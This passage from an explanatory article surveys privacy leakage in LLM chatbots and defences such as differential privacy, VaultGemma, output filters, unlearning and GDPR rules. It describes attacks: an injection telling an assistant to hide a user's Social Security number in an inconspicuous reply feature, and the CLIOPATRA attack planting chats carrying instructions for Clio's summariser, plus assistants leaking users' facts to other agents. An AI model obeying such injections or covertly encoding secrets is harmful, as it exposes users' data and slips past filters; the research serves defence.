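The likely cause is that models avoid the number they have to protect. Suppose a model must protect 47, and a user asks for 1,000 random numbers from 00 to 99. If the model chooses evenly among the other 99, the chance that any of them is missing from the list is only about 0.4%, so a user who sees no 47 can be almost certain that it is the secret. Real models do not choose evenly, so the decoder must first learn how they usually choose. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the protected one.

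A longer secrecy instruction can therefore make a secret easier to recover. For two-digit secrets on Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder's accuracy per digit was 0.054 with a one-line instruction and 0.643 with a long formal policy, compared with 0.1 for guessing. GPT-5.4 showed the same trend, but accuracy on Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed close to 0.7 whatever the wording. These figures are uncertain because the test used only ten secrets and the decoder had been trained on a different instruction.

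Secrets also leak through text other than lists of numbers. When Fairoze and colleagues used real users' requests and deleted every digit from the replies, a decoder still identified a one-digit secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, a decoder read routine texts, such as a letter to a performance review committee, to determine which of a user's stored memories were in the context. It detected 14.0% of them at a false positive rate of 2.4%, while a judge that looked for explicit mentions detected 8.2%. The improvement is modest, and the test covered only one invented user.

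An injection can strengthen the effect by telling the assistant to encode the secret in an inconspicuous feature of its reply. With this method, the researchers recovered a full nine-digit US Social Security number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini never wrote the number out openly, but Claude also did so in 69 of its trials, so a simple filter would have caught the leak in nearly all of Claude's trials.

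To prevent the leak, a developer would have to make the model's replies almost independent of the secret. If the secret is a short number, the developer could train the model to use it as often as any other number. Nobody knows how to do this for secrets in ordinary language, which have no fixed list of alternatives. It is safer to keep the number out of the context and let ordinary code insert it into forms, but then the assistant can't check the number or answer questions about it.

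### Assistants that share too much with each other

Personal data can also leak without an attacker. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, simulated conversations between two assistants, each with its own user's memories. One had a task, such as negotiating with a landlord, and the other played the landlord. Ten invented users, each paired with the nine others on 49 tasks, gave 4,410 dialogues. The users had an average of 147 personal facts each, and GPT-5 judged which were appropriate to share in each task. The researchers then measured

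completeness = necessary facts shared / all necessary facts

leakage rate = inappropriate facts shared / all inappropriate facts

The table gives averages for the first assistant over six turns.

| Model | Completeness | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.405 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.398 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.377 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.330 | 0.022 |
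| Qwen3-8B | 0.278 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.257 | 0.009 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more personal data. "Capable" here means better at completing the task, not larger, since the two smallest models leaked the most. The pattern may arise partly because some models share more facts of every kind, which raises both their task-completion and leakage scores.

Longer conversations increased leakage in some models. Without privacy instructions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking disclosed about 1.6% of the user's facts that were inappropriate for the task after one turn, and 4.9% after six. Qwen3-8B-Thinking's rate hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 8B's stayed below 1%. The assistants leaked most in the first two turns, so limiting conversation length alone will not prevent most of the leakage.

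The easiest defence to apply is an instruction to consider who is sharing the information, who will receive it and for what task. It lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's leakage rate by 0.020, but the rates of the Llama and Qwen3-8B models by no more than 0.002, so it does not work reliably. It barely changed average completeness (0.335 with the instruction, 0.332 without). An instruction to complete the task no matter what raised leakage by 39%.

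A developer can instead train the model to follow norms about what to disclose. Sharma and colleagues cite two such methods. CI-RL rewards a model for reasoning about whether a disclosure fits its context, and PrivAct uses examples of preferred behaviour. But someone has to choose the norms, and people and cultures disagree about them. A model trained on cautious norms may withhold something its user wanted to share.

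Another design, AirGapAgent, gives the model only the data that the current task needs. For example, a model filling in a lender's form never receives the user's diagnosis, so it cannot include it. But the system has to decide in advance which data the task needs. If it withholds a necessary fact, the assistant has to ask the user again or fail the task. The design also does not protect the data that it gives the model.

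### Visible reasoning and inferred traits

The reasoning a model writes before answering can contain data that the answer leaves out. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts containing 11 types of invented personal data, from names to credit card numbers. They then asked the models for the data, either directly or with a request to reason step by step. They counted a leak if the data appeared anywhere in the output.

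| Model | Direct request | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 77% |
| Claude Opus | 46% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56% | 99% |
| Qwen3 | 65% | 94% |
| Mixtral | 92% | 99% |

The average rose from 52.3% to 86.3%. Llama 3.3 revealed Social Security numbers in 4% of direct tests and in every test with reasoning. But the reasoning prompt also required structured output with a list of steps, which may account for some of the increase. In Sharma and colleagues' dialogues, the reasoning versions of the Qwen models leaked only slightly more than the ordinary ones.

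Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of output filter: fixed patterns, a simple word-based classifier, a program that recognises names and similar details, and another language model. None was best for every model. An operator can also hide the reasoning altogether, but then users cannot check how the model reached its answer, and anyone with access to the stored logs can still read the data.

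A system can also infer personal traits that a user never meant to disclose. Li, Song and Fan (2022), in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, studied a chatbot based on GPT-2, using conversations labelled with 4,332 short statements about the speakers, such as that the speaker is vegan. A small network given only the chatbot's internal representation of a message picked the right statement 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for always guessing the most common one. Some inferences were easy because the speaker had stated the trait almost word for word.

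Li and colleagues then trained the chatbot to make its representations uninformative about these traits. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, with almost no loss in the quality of replies. This protects against someone who can access only the representations, but not against someone who can read the messages and use a language model to infer traits from them. The main defence against such a reader is to store and share fewer messages, which leaves the developer less material for improving the system.

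### Summaries of many users' chats

Developers also analyse conversations in bulk to learn how people use their chatbots. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for this, now called Anthropic Insights. A model writes a short description of each chat, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar descriptions and drops small groups. A larger model summarises each remaining group, and another checks the summaries for private information. The developers audited the output for 5,000 conversations and found no private data.

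In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. If the system drops groups of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker submits 49 chats that resemble the target's and contain instructions for the summarising model. If the system groups the target's chat with them, the group reaches 50 and its summary may name the disease.

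The test data combined invented medical chats with 1,000 real conversations on other topics. With Claude models running the system, the best version of the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess from the known details alone. An attacker who answered only when a summary named a disease was always right with Claude models, but could answer for only 17% of the targets. With Qwen models, the attacker could answer for 65% and was almost always right. The system's privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease, and gave over half of them its top rating.

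The attack became harder as the number of chats grew. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it revealed the disease of 2% of targets when tested on Claude models. The test was set up so that the sample included the target's chat and enough of the planted ones. If a study sampled one chat in a thousand, the attacker would have to submit about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would still have only a one in a thousand chance of being selected.

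Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an attack using planted chats as possible but far too difficult for the reward. It says the company publishes a study's dates only afterwards, and staff review every summary before release. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from published summaries and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test planted chats, and that outside researchers who help design a study, or their acquaintances, could have the knowledge and motive to plant them. The risk to any one person therefore seems small as long as the attack remains impractical.

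Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which would force an attacker to plant more chats but would also hide rare uses that researchers may want to study. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on leakage. Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA, a similar system with such a limit, at a weak privacy setting. With Claude models, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were right fell from 100% to 48%. Even at weak settings, the added randomness makes the summaries less useful, for instance by leaving out topics that people discussed.

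## Defences against leakage of training data

A developer can remove personal data before training, limit how much the model learns from any one record during training, or try to keep memorised data from reaching users afterwards. Measures after training are the easiest to add to a finished chatbot, but most leave the data in the weights, so an attacker may still find a way to extract it.

### Cleaning the data

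Data cleaning starts with programs that find names, phone numbers and similar details and delete them or replace them with placeholders. Developers also remove duplicates, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text. For the same reason, Makhlouf and colleagues recommend keeping repeated personal information to a minimum.

Removing duplicate documents does not remove every repetition. If someone signs 50 different emails with the same phone number, all 50 emails stay in the data, and so do all 50 copies of the number. The developer would have to count how often each number occurs and delete the repeats.

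Detection programs also miss things. If a program finds 99% of the phone numbers in 100,000 conversations that contain one each, 1,000 numbers remain. A text can also identify someone without containing any of the details such a program looks for, as when it mentions the only midwife on a small island. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies to conclude that simple anonymisation offers too little protection. Google filters certain personal information out of the data for its Gemma models, but its researchers still detected memorised text in every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025).

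### Changes to the training of task bots

The usual training data for task bots repeats details that the user gave only once, because each turn's example contains the whole booking record so far. Zhang and colleagues propose using the whole conversation as a single example and recording only the new details at each turn. A phone number given in the first turn then appears once in the records instead of once per turn. Training this way requires more GPU memory and more data.

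Another proposed defence is to have the bot copy values from the conversation instead of generating them. An attacker who asks for a record without supplying a conversation would then get blank fields. To encourage copying, the developer changes values at random during training, making the same change in the conversation and the record. Because the values keep changing, the bot can only get them right by looking them up in the conversation.

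Zhang and colleagues expect little loss of accuracy from this, but they report no test of either proposal. The second proposal keeps real phone numbers out of training only if the developer replaces every one of them, because adding altered copies alongside the originals leaves the real numbers in the data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Data cleaning depends on recognising what is private. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

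Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small, training produces much the same model with or without the record, so nobody who examines the model can tell with confidence whether the record was included. The δ term allows for rare outcomes that break this limit. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one random record out of n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

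The inequality also covers everything anyone can compute from the model, including its replies to any number of prompts, so it holds even against attacks not yet invented.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an applicant's conversation was in a clinic's training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, nothing the employer learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e², or about 7.39:

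odds ≤ 7.39 / 99 ≈ 0.075, so probability ≤ 0.075 / 1.075 ≈ 7%

If the same secret is in three records, the employer is comparing a dataset that has all three with one that has none. The factor e² then applies three times, which gives e⁶, or about 403:

odds ≤ 403 / 99 ≈ 4.07, so probability ≤ 4.07 / 5.07 ≈ 80%

These are upper limits, and a real attacker would usually learn less. But with three copies, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker reaching a fairly confident answer.

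### Private gradient descent

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns from each batch of records. Private gradient descent works as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, so that each record has the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for each record separately, and clip it to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖).
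3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the total.
4. Divide by the average batch size and update the weights as usual.
5. Account for the privacy lost over all the steps, which gives the final ε and δ.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise masks changes of that size. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 conversations, with clipping threshold C = 1 and noise multiplier σ = 1. If every conversation raises a certain weight by 0.1 because they all begin with a greeting, the total is 1,000, and noise of about 1 barely changes it. A phone number that occurs in only one conversation can contribute at most 1, so the noise largely masks it.

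A single training step reveals very little about a record, partly because the attacker does not know which batches included it, but the privacy loss adds up over thousands of steps. The developer can compensate with more noise, which slows learning, or with larger batches, which make the noise smaller relative to what the records have in common. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of its private model, recommends training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without privacy.

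### Sequences, conversations and users

The definition does not specify what counts as a record, which matters a great deal for dialogue because people repeat their details. Suppose a patient has three conversations with a clinic's chatbot, each filling two training sequences, and gives their phone number in every sequence. The table shows the effect of applying a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 0 to different units, again with a starting belief of 1%.

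| Unit protected | Units containing the number | ε for all of them together | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 6 | 12 | 99.9% |
| Conversation | 3 | 6 | 80% |
| User | 1 | 2 | 7% |

Differential privacy gives a patient whose number appears in several training examples a useful guarantee only if it protects each user's data as a whole. If a task bot's developer protected each turn separately at ε = 2, a number repeated in ten training examples would have a combined ε of 20, which is too weak to be useful.

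To provide user-level protection, the developer has to clip the combined contribution of all of a user's conversations, so the model learns less from the most active users. The developer also has to know which conversations belong to the same person. Sinha and McKenna consider user-level protection the better choice where data clearly belongs to particular users, but most web text isn't labelled by user. User-level protection also covers people only as authors, not as people mentioned in other users' conversations. If 40 patients mention the same doctor's mobile number, limiting what the model learns from each patient may not prevent it from learning the number.

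### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. At the time, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained it for 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier σ of 0.61.

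Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. The guarantee is weaker for repeated text because each copy counts as a separate record. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though the limit was below three for most sources. Seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of 14, which would allow an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

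Google's researchers tested VaultGemma for memorisation using about a million samples of its training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% edits. They found no memorised text. They did find some in Gemma 2, which used the same data and filters, so private training probably prevented memorisation that filtering had not. However, the test would miss a phone number reproduced on its own, because it requires 50 matching tokens.

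The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The 2025 private model is roughly comparable to GPT-2, from 2019. Gemma 3's newer design and training methods may explain part of its lead over the private model. The largest drop was in factual questions, as expected, because the private training method suppresses whatever occurs rarely.

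VaultGemma still seems to be the largest model of its kind. In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example of private pretraining and found that it wrote less accurate articles than ordinary Gemma models.

### Private fine-tuning

A developer can also start from an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning. This takes far less compute but protects only the fine-tuning data. Whatever the model memorised in pretraining stays in the weights, so the VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

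Ramesh and colleagues measured how private fine-tuning affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products and scientific topics that had no article when GPT-J was trained. They then asked it to write articles on those topics, split each article into single claims, and had another model check the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

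| GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost more than half of the improvement, and all of it on AI topics at ε = 8. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but human raters also found more errors in the private model's articles. The private models invented facts instead of leaving out the ones they had not learned. Noise flattens the model's probabilities, which makes wrong tokens more likely. A private chatbot may therefore reveal fewer memorised phone numbers but make up more, some of which may belong to real people.

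The formal protection in this experiment was also weak. At ε = 8, an attacker's belief in a correct guess could rise from 1% to 97%, even if the secret appeared in only one sequence. With a guarantee this weak, the developer cannot rely on the mathematics alone, although an attack does not necessarily exist.

These results come from encyclopaedia articles, and private training may be even harder on dialogue. The method needs large datasets and batches, so Ramesh and colleagues added 20,000 random articles to their data, but a clinic may have only a few thousand conversations. One alternative is to fine-tune a model privately on the real conversations, have it write artificial ones, and train the chatbot on those. The privacy guarantee carries over to the chatbot, but so do any errors in the artificial conversations.

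Users also have to trust that the developer added the noise. In October 2026, Google announced a system that learns from data on many people's devices and lets outsiders verify the privacy guarantee. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes the system.

### Whether the guarantee fits language

The main objection to differential privacy for language is that private information is not confined to single records. A patient's diagnosis may appear in their own chats, a relative's messages and a pharmacy's emails. No unit of protection covers all of these, because the developer usually cannot tell that they concern the same person.

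The protection that differential privacy gives information depends on how often it occurs in the training data, whereas under contextual integrity, privacy depends on the setting the information came from. A model trained with differential privacy can learn both a shop's phone number and a harassment victim's home address if each appears on 50 web pages, but it will probably not learn a harmless fact that appears on only one public page.

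The argument for differential privacy is that no other defence limits what an unknown attack can achieve. ChatGPT seemed to reveal very little training data until researchers asked it to repeat a word. If differential privacy is implemented correctly, its limit on leakage also holds against new attacks of this kind.

This reply is convincing for a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customers' conversations, because the company knows which account each conversation came from and can protect users instead of sequences. It is much less convincing for pretraining on web text, where nobody knows how many sequences contain a given person's address. Data cleaning can help there. In the employer example, deleting two of the three records lowers the limit from 80% back to 7% without extra noise.

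### Refusals and output filters

After pretraining, developers can train a chatbot to refuse requests for personal data. Chat training as a whole hides most memorised text but does not remove it, as the attack on ChatGPT showed.

Later training may also undo some of this protection. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites a 2026 paper whose title states that reinforcement learning on harmless facts "amplifies leakage of memorized private data".

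The simplest output filter blocks anything that looks like a phone number or an email address. In Makhlouf and colleagues' tests of GPT-Neo, such a filter would have blocked, on average per test, all 15 real Enron phone numbers and 924 other strings that looked like phone numbers. It would also make a chatbot less useful to people who ask it for the numbers of restaurants and pharmacies.

The developer can block output that matches the training data. Such a filter has to ignore short matches, because common phrases occur in many texts. If it looks for matches of 50 tokens, it misses a phone number in a new sentence or a lightly reworded passage. Tests on OLMo 2 suggest that exact matching misses most of what a model reproduces.

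A matching filter can help an attacker, who can paste in a conversation and ask the chatbot to repeat it. If the filter blocks only text from the training data, a blocked reply confirms that the conversation was in that data, far more reliably than most membership tests could. The developer can exempt text that the user has just supplied, but then the filter must distinguish text repeated from the user's message from text recalled from training. No filter helps once an attacker has the model's weights, because the attacker can run the model without the filter.

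### Unlearning

Someone may ask a company to delete their data after it has trained a model on it. The sure way to remove the data's influence is to train again without it, which for a large model is usually too expensive. Unlearning methods try to reach nearly the same result by adjusting the finished model. A common approach makes the unwanted text less probable and keeps other text probable:

minimise L(other text) − λ · L(unwanted text)

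where L is the usual training loss and λ sets how strongly to suppress the unwanted text. Other methods look for the parts of the network that seem to store a private detail and edit them.

Unlearning a passage by lowering its probability does not necessarily remove the information in it. The model may still give a phone number from the passage in response to a different question, or in another language. Unlearning can also lower the probability too much. Ranking the number last among a billion candidates is as suspicious as ranking it first, because a model that had never seen the number would rarely do either. Unlearning should make the model behave as if it had never trained on the text, rather than make it avoid the text.

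Other kinds of further training remove little of what a model learned from its training data. Chat training preserved most of the effect of the documents Banaei and colleagues inserted, and Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning made no significant difference to how accurately GPT-J wrote about articles from its pretraining data. Unlearning methods may do better because they target specific text, but their test results are hard to trust. Thaker and colleagues call unlearning benchmarks "weak measures of progress" in a 2025 position paper cited in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026).

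User-level differential privacy with a small ε would make most unlearning unnecessary, because the model would already be close to one that had never trained on a given user's data.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer benefits if a trained model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a test for this in December 2024. Under EDPB (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the probability of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the probability of someone obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant.

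Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. A public model will therefore usually need stronger protection than one that only a company's employees can use. Because the test applies to every person, a low average rate of leakage is not enough.

The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures that count in a developer's favour, but it does not name an acceptable ε or say what probability of leakage is insignificant. It notes that output filters may do nothing against direct extraction, and that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If a developer cannot document effective measures, an authority may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

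In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about data whose names had been replaced by codes. The court held that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) adopts this approach. One could argue that a model is personal data for its developer, who can check outputs against the training text, but anonymous for a customer who cannot. This argument would be weak if strangers could extract working phone numbers from the model.

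Courts have come closest to the technical question of whether a model stores its training data when deciding copyright cases. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music collecting society argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the Munich Regional Court largely agreed, though the EU Court of Justice will probably have the final word. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, contrasts this with the ruling in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Developers tend to describe memorisation differently. The VaultGemma team writes that a model does not contain a copy of its training data, but memorises attributes from which it can sometimes generate that data. The EDPB's test depends on whether someone can obtain the data, so a developer cannot pass it just by showing that the weights contain no readable copy.

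Enforcement of the GDPR against chatbot developers has been limited. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes it as the only final European decision about the launch of ChatGPT, and the court had not yet published its reasons. Informal pressure has had more effect. After the Irish authority intervened in 2024, Meta delayed its plan to train on Europeans' public posts by almost a year, and added output filters and removed identifying details from the data before going ahead.
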